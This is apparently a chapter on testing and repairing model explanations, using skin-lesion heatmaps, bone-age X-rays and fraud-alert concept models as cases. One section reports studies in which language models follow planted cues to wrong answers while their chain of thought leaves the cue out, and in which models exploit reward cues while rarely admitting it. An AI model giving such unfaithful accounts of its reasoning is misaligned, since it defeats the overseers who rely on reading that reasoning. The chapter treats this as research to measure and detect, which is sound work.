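
Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones. A photograph of one mole in the centre is the kind of image they warn about. The hospital would learn more by testing on photographs that contain both a mole and a ruler, and it should keep testing any method that passes.

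### Planting a fault

A stricter check is to test the explanation method on a model that engineers have deliberately made faulty. Because they know the fault, they know what a faithful explanation should show and can check whether the method shows it. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They trained other networks to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted feature moved more than 85% of suitable inputs into the associated class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

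On X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from the faulty bone-age model mostly highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from the normal model, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a bright spot on the tag was weak evidence that a model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

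An auditor usually doesn't know what the fault is, and may only see images that don't reveal it. The researchers simulated this situation by comparing heatmaps from the faulty and normal models on X-rays without the tag, and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to the fault. However, for three of the four methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak on the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. An auditor could hardly use that difference, though, because a hospital has no fault-free copy of its model for comparison.

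The same study asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median answers for a faulty classifier.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
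| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier. Someone has to think of a concept before the method can score it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing the methods. The dermatologists in DeGrave's audit noticed features that nobody had listed in advance, but they compared pairs of images and knew the field.

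A planted fault also tends to be easier to find than a real one. The planted tag was visible, always looked the same and almost completely controlled the output, whereas a real classifier may use a ruler only when the mole is ambiguous. The hospital therefore has good reason to distrust a heatmap method that misses a planted ruler. If the method finds the ruler, the engineers should repeat the test with a fainter one that appears in fewer training images.

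### Asking people to predict the model

An explanation can depend on the model and still tell people little about what the model will do. In a prediction test, reviewers use explanations to predict the model's output. The test needs a comparison without explanations, because a dermatologist can often predict a good classifier's output by diagnosing the mole. If dermatologists predict 30 of 50 outputs correctly without heatmaps and 41 of 50 on similar cases with them, the heatmaps improved their accuracy by 22 percentage points. The test should include many cases where the classifier is wrong, since medical knowledge helps least there.

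When an explanation is in words, engineers can check some of its predictions without reviewers. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own statements, describes a test in which the tester changes the factors given as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. For example, if the stated reason for flagging an order is a suspicious delivery address, replacing that address with the customer's usual one should clear the alert, provided nothing else in the order is suspicious.

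*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) notes that an explanation can let an observer reproduce a prediction and still omit a cue that influenced it. For example, a heatmap that highlights only the mole could help an observer predict the model's output well for every photograph without a ruler, even if the model also relies on rulers. The test cases therefore have to include the features that the engineers suspect.

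### Cues that language models leave out

A language model with random weights would write gibberish, so tests of self-explanations and chains of thought usually change the question or the reasoning text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a model must judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football. After the options swap places, it picks B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but neither mentions the answer's position.

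Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls the foundational demonstration. They inserted cues that pushed a model towards a particular answer. In one version, the first option was the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt. Models followed such cues to wrong answers and wrote reasoning that justified those answers without mentioning the cue.

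Later studies count the omissions. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful procedure. The testers choose questions that the model answers correctly, add a cue that suggests a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to it. The result is

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning admits the cue's influence / all switches

If 80 of 200 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the cue's influence in 30 of those 80, the rate is 37.5%. The 120 answers that stayed the same are left out of the calculation, because there is no sign that the cue affected them.

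Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, put six kinds of cue in multiple-choice exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's main results as the rates at which models mentioned the cue, which were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. When training with rewards led models to exploit cues more often, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. These rates look low, but older models may do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

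Young's own tests covered 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training method than on size. They also depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges the cue. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so an auditor should not compare rates from different studies.

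An audit also depends on which text the auditor can read. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading cue. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the cue. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the cases where the cue had an effect. A company that shows its reviewers the final answer without the reasoning makes their audit much weaker.

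Zaman and Srivastava object that omitting a cue makes a chain of thought incomplete but does not make it unfaithful. In their experiments with three small models, the cue test marked at least 80% of the cases as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those cases, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model must have depended on the text, so the test counted the original chain as faithful. More than 20% of the chains passed this test in many settings, and 60% passed in one.

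They also generated many chains of thought for the same question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the others. When the cue was hidden in formatting or metadata, generating more chains hardly raised that chance.

The objection is right about definitions, but it does little to help an auditor. A reviewer normally sees one explanation and needs to know what decided the case, so an omission can hide a shortcut even if every sentence in the reasoning is accurate. The extra attempts are useful for diagnosis because, if some of them mention the cue, engineers have a lead that the original text did not contain.

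Other tests alter the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the altered part. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that most existing tests evaluate a whole response, so they do not show which steps mattered. Experts who object to one sentence in a long chain of thought need a test of that sentence.

Companies that buy a language model cannot assume that its developer has done this work. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Outsiders can run such tests too, and one group has evaluated 18 frontier models.

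### Whether convincing explanations are more faithful

Expert approval of an explanation is evidence about the model only if convincing explanations are usually faithful, and Agarwal and colleagues expect that they are not. They argue that developers train language models to sound like sensible people, and that demand for user-friendly products may make explanations more plausible at the expense of faithfulness. Their position paper did not measure whether this happens. Guided backpropagation, whose neat heatmaps respond little to changes in the model, shows that a method can be plausible without being faithful.

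Yeo and colleagues found a positive correlation. They used activation patching, which copies parts of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran a model on a normal question and on a version in which a few changed words reversed the correct answer. They then copied the internal state at one word and one layer from the normal run into the changed run and measured how much of the original output returned. Repeating this across words and layers gives a table of the internal states that mattered. With *C*ₐ as the table for the answer and *C*ₑ as the table for the explanation, the score is

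CaF = 1 − *d*(*C*ₑ, *C*ₐ)

where *d* is the cosine distance, which compares the patterns in the two tables and ignores their overall size. A score of 1 means that the same internal states mattered, in the same proportions, for both the answer and the explanation.

The study covered six versions of Google's Gemma 2, in three sizes, with and without training to follow instructions, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to rate plausibility. On two tasks, models with more plausible explanations also had higher faithfulness scores, but the researchers urge caution because the sample was small. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to do better on both measures, which may account for much of the correlation. The result also compares averages between models, whereas an expert reviews individual explanations from a single model, and the more convincing of these may not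 be the more faithful. An explanation can also draw on the same internal states as the answer and still describe them wrongly.

Neither side has shown how the two qualities relate in the explanations that experts see in practice, so an auditor should not yet treat a high approval rate as evidence of faithfulness.

### When the measures disagree

Faithfulness measures often rank the same models differently. Yeo and colleagues applied two other measures alongside their own. One inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. The other, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to check whether the same input words mattered for both the answer and the explanation. The table shows the results for two instruction-trained models on common-sense questions.

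| Measure | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 57 | 59 |
| CC-SHAP | 89 | 15 |
| Activation patching | 39 | 37 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within each row. The models score about equally on two of the measures, but the larger one does far worse on CC-SHAP. The measures also have known weaknesses. For example, the inserted-word test counts an explanation as faithful whenever the answer stays the same, so a model can score well just by being hard to distract. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and kind of explanation.

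An auditor can still draw firm conclusions about particular cases. If adding only a ruler to images changes a classifier's results from benign to "melanoma", the classifier responds to rulers, regardless of any faithfulness score. If a language model switches to a wrong answer after someone inserts a cue, and its reasoning omits the cue, that reasoning doesn't fully explain the answer. A good result supports a narrower conclusion, because a model's reasoning may include a professor's opinion but omit a formatting pattern. Engineers can also run the same test on the same cases before and after a repair, though repeated use creates other problems.

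Some findings will remain unresolved, and the auditor should report them that way. If the explanation for a fraud alert cites the delivery address, but the alert remains after engineers correct the address, they know the alert did not depend on the address alone. They do not yet know whether the model did not use the address or also used another factor that the explanation omitted. To find out, they could change the other details of the order one at a time, and then in pairs.

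## Correcting the model after an audit

Once an input test has confirmed that the hospital's classifier responds to rulers, the engineers can change the photographs it learns from, add a term to the training objective that discourages it from using rulers, or edit the classifier's internal activations. Some of these corrections require the dermatologists only to mark whether each photograph contains a ruler, while others require them to outline every ruler.

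### Changing the training data

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 melanomas, 400 of them with a ruler, and 9,000 harmless moles, 900 of them with a ruler. Of the photographs with a ruler, 400 in 1,300 (31%) show a melanoma, compared with 600 in 8,700 (7%) of those without. The network can use this difference to predict melanoma without using any features of the lesion.

Deleting all 1,300 photographs with rulers would remove 40% of the melanomas, which are already scarce. It would also leave no rulers in the training data, so the retrained network's predictions might be unpredictable when a photograph contains one.

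Rebalancing keeps every photograph but changes how much each one counts. If each mole with a ruler counts four times and every other mole counts two-thirds, rulers appear in 40% of the weighted moles, the same share as among the melanomas. The ruler then no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

Adding counter-examples achieves the same balance with new images. The engineers could paste rulers into 2,700 photographs of harmless moles without rulers, which also brings the share to 40%. However, the network might then learn that a pasted ruler means a harmless mole, so they should also paste rulers into some melanoma photographs and adjust the numbers. Real photographs of harmless moles beside rulers would be better.

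All these changes require someone to find the photographs with rulers. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues shorten the search with a score, *s*(*x*), which measures how strongly a feature registers inside the network. They fit the score on a few known examples and rank the remaining images by it. People check the highest-ranked images, correct the labels and refit the score. The ranking also turned up rulers that the existing labels had missed.

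The engineers have to choose the layer carefully. On VGG-16, a standard image network, the average precision of the ranking for pacemakers in chest X-rays ranged from 0.16 to 0.87 depending on the layer. A score of 1 means every image with a pacemaker ranks above every image without one. For rulers, the average precision was at least 0.85 in all four layers tested.

Pahde and colleagues accept that retraining on changed data works, but object that it requires the full training set, can be expensive and may discard useful information. A hospital that bought its classifier may not have the training set.

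Some faults come from the recorded outcomes, and more data of the same kind will not remove them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model for pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of readmission to hospital. Patients with asthma are in greater danger, but they had received better care from the start and so did better. Records from another hospital with the same practice would repeat the pattern. A doctor knows that this association is misleading, and the engineers need a way to use that knowledge in training.

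### Penalising the wrong explanation

An explanation penalty is a term in the training loss that punishes a model when its explanation points to something experts have ruled out. Ross and colleagues train a network to minimise

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The index *n* runs over the training photographs, *k* over the classes and *j* over the pixel values of a photograph. The part before λ₁ is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the network gives the correct diagnosis a high probability. In it, *y*ₙₖ is 1 if photograph *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class.

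The term that starts with λ₁ is the penalty. The experts' mask *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if they marked pixel *j* of photograph *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. *x*ₙⱼ is the value of that pixel, and the derivative ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ measures how much the summed log probabilities change when the value changes slightly. Squaring the derivative makes increases and decreases count alike and penalizes large changes much more than small ones.

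The last part keeps the network's weights θᵢ small, a standard precaution against overfitting. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalty and of this last part.

Suppose the derivative at one ruler pixel is 0.2 and λ₁ is 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues mostly used. The pixel adds 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 to the loss. If training halves the derivative, the pixel adds 10. A pixel on the mole adds nothing, however large its derivative, because the mask is 0 there.

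Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant pixels instead, but decided against it. Even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when a case lies far from the decision threshold, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because experts may draw the masks imprecisely.

Engineers usually choose a constant like λ₁ by its accuracy on a validation set, images held back from training. If rulers accompany melanomas in those images too, this method favours values that leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low did little harm, but a far higher one made the network no better than guessing.

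They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares masked, the network scored about 96% on the test images, matching the test accuracy of a network trained on clean digits.

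The penalty may not need many masks. In a simpler test, tiny coloured images could be classified by either of two rules, and the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made it learn the other rule. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 marked images were enough. Dermatologists could outline 50 rulers during one quarterly review, though real rulers vary far more than fixed corners do.

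With two classes, the formula has a weakness near the decision threshold. If *p* is the probability of melanoma and *z* the raw score from which the network computes it, then

∂/∂*x* [log *p* + log(1 − *p*)] = (1 − 2*p*) · ∂*z*/∂*x*

At *p* = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero, so the model is not penalised for relying on a ruler in borderline cases, where the ruler could change the diagnosis. Training on clearer cases will probably reduce this reliance in borderline ones too, because the model uses the same weights for every photograph, but the formula does not guarantee it. Penalising the gradient of the raw score avoids the problem.

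When experts can't say in advance which pixels are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train a network, mark the inputs it relied on most as off limits, and train another. Repeating this produces several networks that may be similarly accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose between them. On the digits, the second network ignored the grey squares well enough to recover normal accuracy, although no expert had marked them. Some later networks went back to using the squares, so experts still have to check each one.

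### Experts correcting explanations during training

Experts finish an audit before anyone corrects the model, but in explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019, they correct it during training. In each round, the expert sees a prediction with its explanation and corrects the explanation if necessary, and the model trains on the correction before the next round. If a dermatologist crosses out a ruler, engineers can use the crossed-out area as a mask in the penalty or create counter-examples by changing the pixels inside it.

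In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues object that reviewing predictions one at a time is slow and laborious. A dermatologist who spent half a minute outlining each ruler would need more than eight hours to outline 1,000 of them. Examining cases one by one also makes it hard to see a pattern across many patients.

Better software can reduce the work of finding and correcting faults. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) introduces DeepFuse, a tool for engineers who build image classifiers. In preliminary research, engineers had described heatmaps as indispensable but exhausting to use, because they had to look for faults by rule of thumb. They also found it very hard to use what they learned to steer a network. DeepFuse helps them search systematically for unreasonable heatmaps and redraw the boundaries of the regions the network should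 rely on, then uses those boundaries to revise the network.

In a study with 12 engineers, participants used DeepFuse to build a model that was more accurate than the state of the art and had more reasonable explanations. The gain in accuracy is more informative than the better explanations, because the tool is designed to make explanations follow the boundaries that people draw. The participants were experts in neural networks, so the study doesn't show how well doctors would work with such a tool. For skin lesions, a dermatologist would at least need to check the boundaries.

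### Suppressing an internal direction

Outlines are useless against a fault that has no outline, such as the pink tint in DeGrave's audit, which can cover the whole photograph. Engineers can instead work with the direction *h* that represents the feature in one layer of the network. To find it, they only need to know which photographs have the feature. While the classifier runs, they can replace the activations *a*(*x*) with

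*a*′(*x*) = *a*(*x*) − λ(*x*) · *h*

where λ(*x*) is the amount to remove from photograph *x*. Suppose *h* has length 1, a photograph with a ruler scores 7 along it and photographs without rulers score 2 on average. The engineers set λ(*x*) to 5, and the later layers receive the ruler signal of an ordinary photograph. This requires no retraining.

Alternatively, the engineers can add the direction to every photograph's activations during a short period of further training. The ruler signal then appears with every diagnosis, so the network learns to ignore it. The altered activations serve as counter-examples, so no one has to paste rulers into the images.

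Both methods depend on how cleanly *h* isolates the feature. A network may represent natural variation in skin tone together with a colour pattern that signals melanoma. Removing the direction for skin tone would then also remove part of the melanoma signal. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage.

### When heatmaps and behaviour disagree

*Reveal to Revise* compares these corrections on the same networks and measures their effects on both the heatmaps and the diagnoses. Pahde and colleagues planted a short text in 10% of the melanoma training photographs, varying its size, position and angle. They later added the text to all the test photographs, so a network that treated it as a sign of melanoma would misdiagnose most of the lesions that weren't melanoma. For each correction, they retrained only the network's last layer, with ten passes through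 the training data. The uncorrected networks received the same extra training without the correction.

Unlike the original formula, their penalty uses the gradient of the raw score, and it divides by the overall size of the gradient because gradients in deep networks vary widely. Dividing also prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its gradients everywhere.

The table shows results for three standard image networks. Relevance is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls on the text.

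| Network | Correction | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 | Explanation penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Explanation penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Explanation penalty | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
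| EfficientNet-B0 | Added direction | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

With the penalty, VGG-16 still misdiagnosed two-thirds of the photographs containing the text, although a reviewer who saw only the heatmaps would conclude that the problem was almost solved. Pahde and colleagues think that the text's signal was too strong for this network and that retraining the last layer was not enough for it to learn another way to diagnose. The earlier layers did not change, so the last layer could only reweight features they had learned with the text present.

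On EfficientNet-B0, the heatmaps would have led to the opposite mistake, rejecting a correction that worked. After engineers added the direction, which acts as an internal counter-example, relevance on the text rose slightly, but accuracy rose by 49 percentage points. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this correction encourages the network to develop other strategies without directly penalizing its use of the text.

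A heatmap therefore doesn't show whether the repair worked. A penalty can even change the explanation while leaving the model's decisions much as they were. The accuracy figures are also an imperfect test, because the added text sometimes covers part of the lesion, and even a perfectly corrected network could lose some accuracy on those photographs.

Several repairs succeeded. The penalty more than doubled the accuracy of both ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on images with the planted text, and Pahde and colleagues found it the most consistent method overall. On hand X-rays with similar planted text, it raised VGG-16's accuracy from 13.6% to 58.5% without reducing accuracy on the original images.

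The bone-age networks also used a real shortcut, the lead letter "L" beside the hand. With the added direction, ResNet-18's accuracy on X-rays with the letter pasted in rose from 66.6% to 74.4%, while relevance on the letter fell only slightly, from 23.3% to 21.4%. The penalty reduced that relevance more, to 16.4%, but raised accuracy only to 68.9%.

The three-round correction of the skin-lesion network shows the same separation on a smaller scale. Pahde and colleagues kept each round's explanation penalty during later rounds so the network would not relearn a shortcut it had dropped. Each table cell gives the relevance assigned to the feature, then the accuracy on images with that feature pasted in.

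| After correcting for | Ink | Band-aids | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4%, 71.8% | 45.5%, 71.5% | 24.2%, 68.7% |
| Ink | 13.1%, 72.2% | 35.0%, 72.6% | 21.3%, 68.4% |
| Ink and band-aids | 12.8%, 72.3% | 16.8%, 74.6% | 16.8%, 68.6% |
| Ink, band-aids and rulers | 14.6%, 72.4% | 15.7%, 74.5% | 8.5%, 71.8% |

During the first two rounds, relevance on rulers fell by almost a third, although nobody had targeted them. Accuracy on images with rulers did not improve until the third round. After round two, an engineer who relied on heatmaps might have thought the ruler problem was partly solved.

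Correcting one shortcut did not create a new one in this experiment. Pahde and colleagues warn that correction might create new shortcuts when engineers retrain more of the network to remove a stronger one. Retraining only the last layer may therefore carry less of this risk, but on VGG-16 it was too weak to stop the model from relying on the planted text.

### Whether expert masks help with new patients

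A corrected model should also work on patients who differ from those in the training data. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether masks help models do this and whether better heatmaps accompany better diagnoses. The researchers built two chest X-ray tasks in which a shortcut worked during training but misled the network afterwards.

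In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in testing 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two sources differed visibly. In the other task, the networks had to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest took the place of the source. The masks were boxes around the areas that showed the disease.

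Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using the masks:

- the penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to everything outside the mask
- GradMask, a similar penalty on the difference between the two class scores
- training on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled
- ActDiff, which penalises differences between the network's activations for the full image and for the shuffled one
- an adversarial method, in which a second network tries to tell those activations apart and the first learns to prevent it

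In the table, AUC is the chance that a network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap measures how closely the strongest part of the heatmap matches the mask, and 1 is a perfect match. All values are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
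|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial method | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Some of the methods greatly improved diagnosis. ActDiff raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68, but its heatmaps matched the boxes slightly less well than those of the uncorrected network. GradMask had the best heatmaps on this task but diagnosed no better than chance. On the heart task, shuffling pixels gave the highest average AUC but did not improve the heatmaps.

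The penalty of Ross and colleagues did not help on either task, although it worked in *Reveal to Revise*. The masks may explain part of the difference. Pahde and colleagues marked the shortcut itself, whereas Viviano and colleagues marked the region that should matter and penalised everything else. The direction of the beam changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so the network could still use the shortcut inside the marked region. Pahde and colleagues also used a modified penalty and corrected networks that were already trained.

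Training with masks can make a model worse when there is no shortcut to remove. When Viviano and colleagues balanced the sources, the uncorrected network reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task, while the mask-based method ActDiff reached only 0.63. On pneumonia, no method beat the uncorrected network's 0.76. The hospital should therefore run an input test before it corrects the model for rulers.

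Heatmaps and performance improved together in an artificial task, where the network had to count crosses and a small box in the corner gave away the answer, but not on the X-rays. Viviano and colleagues now doubt that heatmaps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and that the differences between training and test images were extreme. The results are good evidence against judging a correction by its heatmap, but they don't show that heatmaps and performance are unrelated in every setting.

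### Later corrections by the same group

Pahde and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, which covers newer networks and also heart recordings. It includes a penalty on the internal direction:

(∇ₐ *f*(*a*(*x*)) · *h*)²

Here *f* is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and ∇ₐ *f* is the gradient of its output with respect to the activations. The penalty is large if moving the activations along *h* would change the output. It resembles the penalty of Ross and colleagues but does not require an outline of the feature.

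In one experiment, 20% of the melanoma photographs used for training had an added black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view. ViT, or vision transformer, is a newer type of image network.

| Network | Correction | Relevance on the circle | Accuracy with the circle | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 45% | 25% | 85% |
| VGG-16 | Explanation penalty | 5% | 73% | 82% |
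| VGG-16 | Suppressed direction | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| VGG-16 | Suppressed only in selected images | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 55% | 28% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | Explanation penalty | 53% | 51% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 | Penalty on the direction | 42% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | None | 16% | 27% | 81% |
| ViT | Explanation penalty | 7% | 59% | 77% |
| ViT | Penalty on the direction | 14% | 31% | 81% |

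The explanation penalty was the best correction for VGG-16 and ViT, and the penalty on the direction was the best for ResNet-50. On VGG-16, suppressing the direction in every photograph halved accuracy on clean images. Suppressing it only in photographs that met a condition, such as a high score along *h*, avoided almost all of that loss.

The penalty on the direction worked well on two of the three networks when the fault had no outline in the image. Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The penalty raised accuracy on brightened test images from 53% to 82% on VGG-16 and from 44% to 79% on ResNet-50, but only from 25% to 31% on ViT.

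They also tested whether software could draw the masks for the explanation penalty. The software computed a heatmap of the score along *h* and turned the strongest area into a mask. With these masks, VGG-16 reached 73% accuracy on photographs with the circle, the same as with exact masks. ResNet-50 reached 43%, compared with 51% with exact masks. For some networks, dermatologists could therefore check a sample of automatic masks instead of drawing them all.

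Measuring the network's internal response can overstate a repair, just as a heatmap can. On ViT, penalising movement along *h* reduced the measured sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy with the circle present rose by only four points. The engineers had tested only *h*, the direction they had penalised, so the network could still have received the circle's signal through other directions.

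The heart recordings show that overall accuracy can also hide a fault. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half the training recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle, one of 23 conditions the network had to recognise. When they added the noise to all the test recordings, overall accuracy was still 94%, but the network wrongly reported the condition in 43% of patients who did not have it. Suppressing the noise direction cut that rate to 2%, while overall accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Measured sensitivity to the noise rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. After correction, the hospital should therefore count how many harmless moles the classifier mislabels as melanoma, separately for pictures with and without a ruler, and check that it still finds the melanomas.

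## Correcting the explanation after an audit

If tests show that the hospital's classifier is sound and the heatmap method is at fault, the engineers leave the classifier alone and replace the method. The new method has to pass the same tests before the dermatologists see its heatmaps.

Audits also find explanations that may be accurate but mean little to their readers, such as a list of raw input features with a score beside each. Engineers can reword these explanations or express them in the experts' own concepts. They can also train a language model to explain itself better.

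### Rewording explanations for their readers

A language model can turn a list of scores into a readable paragraph. Herrewijnen and colleagues see promise in this but warn that the model may read too much into the scores, omit some of them or invent causes. They recommend restrictive prompts, a fixed output format and a check of the text. For a fraud alert, software could reject any paragraph that names a factor missing from the original list or reverses the effect of a listed one.

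Engineers who write the text themselves also struggle. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning to write explanations for a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Most of the students had worked as data scientists or software engineers, if only as interns. Nurses or volunteers would operate the device, so the task required both a general guide to it and an explanation of each patient's result.

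In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Neither the policy's length nor its stated purpose made much difference. Nearly all the students' explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the eye image, often with no description of what the highlights meant, and one student printed the raw scores for the top row of pixels. In the second experiment, the remaining 70 students were graded on whether they followed the policy. They met more of its requirements, but 86% of their explanations for patients still required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 88% in the first experiment.

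One of the better texts began "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", then described the possible damage and urged the patient to see a specialist. A patient can act on this text, but it gives an auditor no reason for the diagnosis. The device may therefore need a separate explanation for auditors.

The students had no access to nurses or patients, though a company might. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves, and they acknowledge that their backgrounds may have made them stricter than ordinary users. Still, students often claimed to have followed the policy when they plainly had not, so engineers should test new wording on its intended readers instead of relying on their own judgement.

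### Explaining fraud alerts in analysts' terms

Rewording changes only the last step. Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, built the analysts' vocabulary into the model. Their system, JOEL, comes from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. It is a neural network that first scores each transaction on concepts such as "suspicious email", "suspicious delivery" and "good customer history". A final layer then computes the fraud decision from those scores, which also serve as the explanation. Training minimises the sum of two losses,

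*L* = *L*_decision + *L*_concepts

so the network has to get both the decision and the concepts right.

This requires transactions with concept labels, and the team had none at first. The online retailer that supplied the data had an older system of hand-written rules. The team, supervised by fraud specialists, drew up about 300 links between these rules and concepts. For example, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week implies "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Software could then use the links to label 9.3 million transactions.

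The team trained 71 versions of the network and kept the one that caught the most fraud, 22.8%, while wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate transactions. Its concept scores matched the rules well, with a mean AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Three of the company's fraud analysts then reviewed 1,561 transactions and chose the concepts that applied to each. The team used 1,000 of these to retrain the network and the other 561 to test it. The table shows how well the scores matched the analysts' choices for some of the concepts.

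| Concept | AUC before feedback | AUC after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Published mean | 0.54 | 0.61 |

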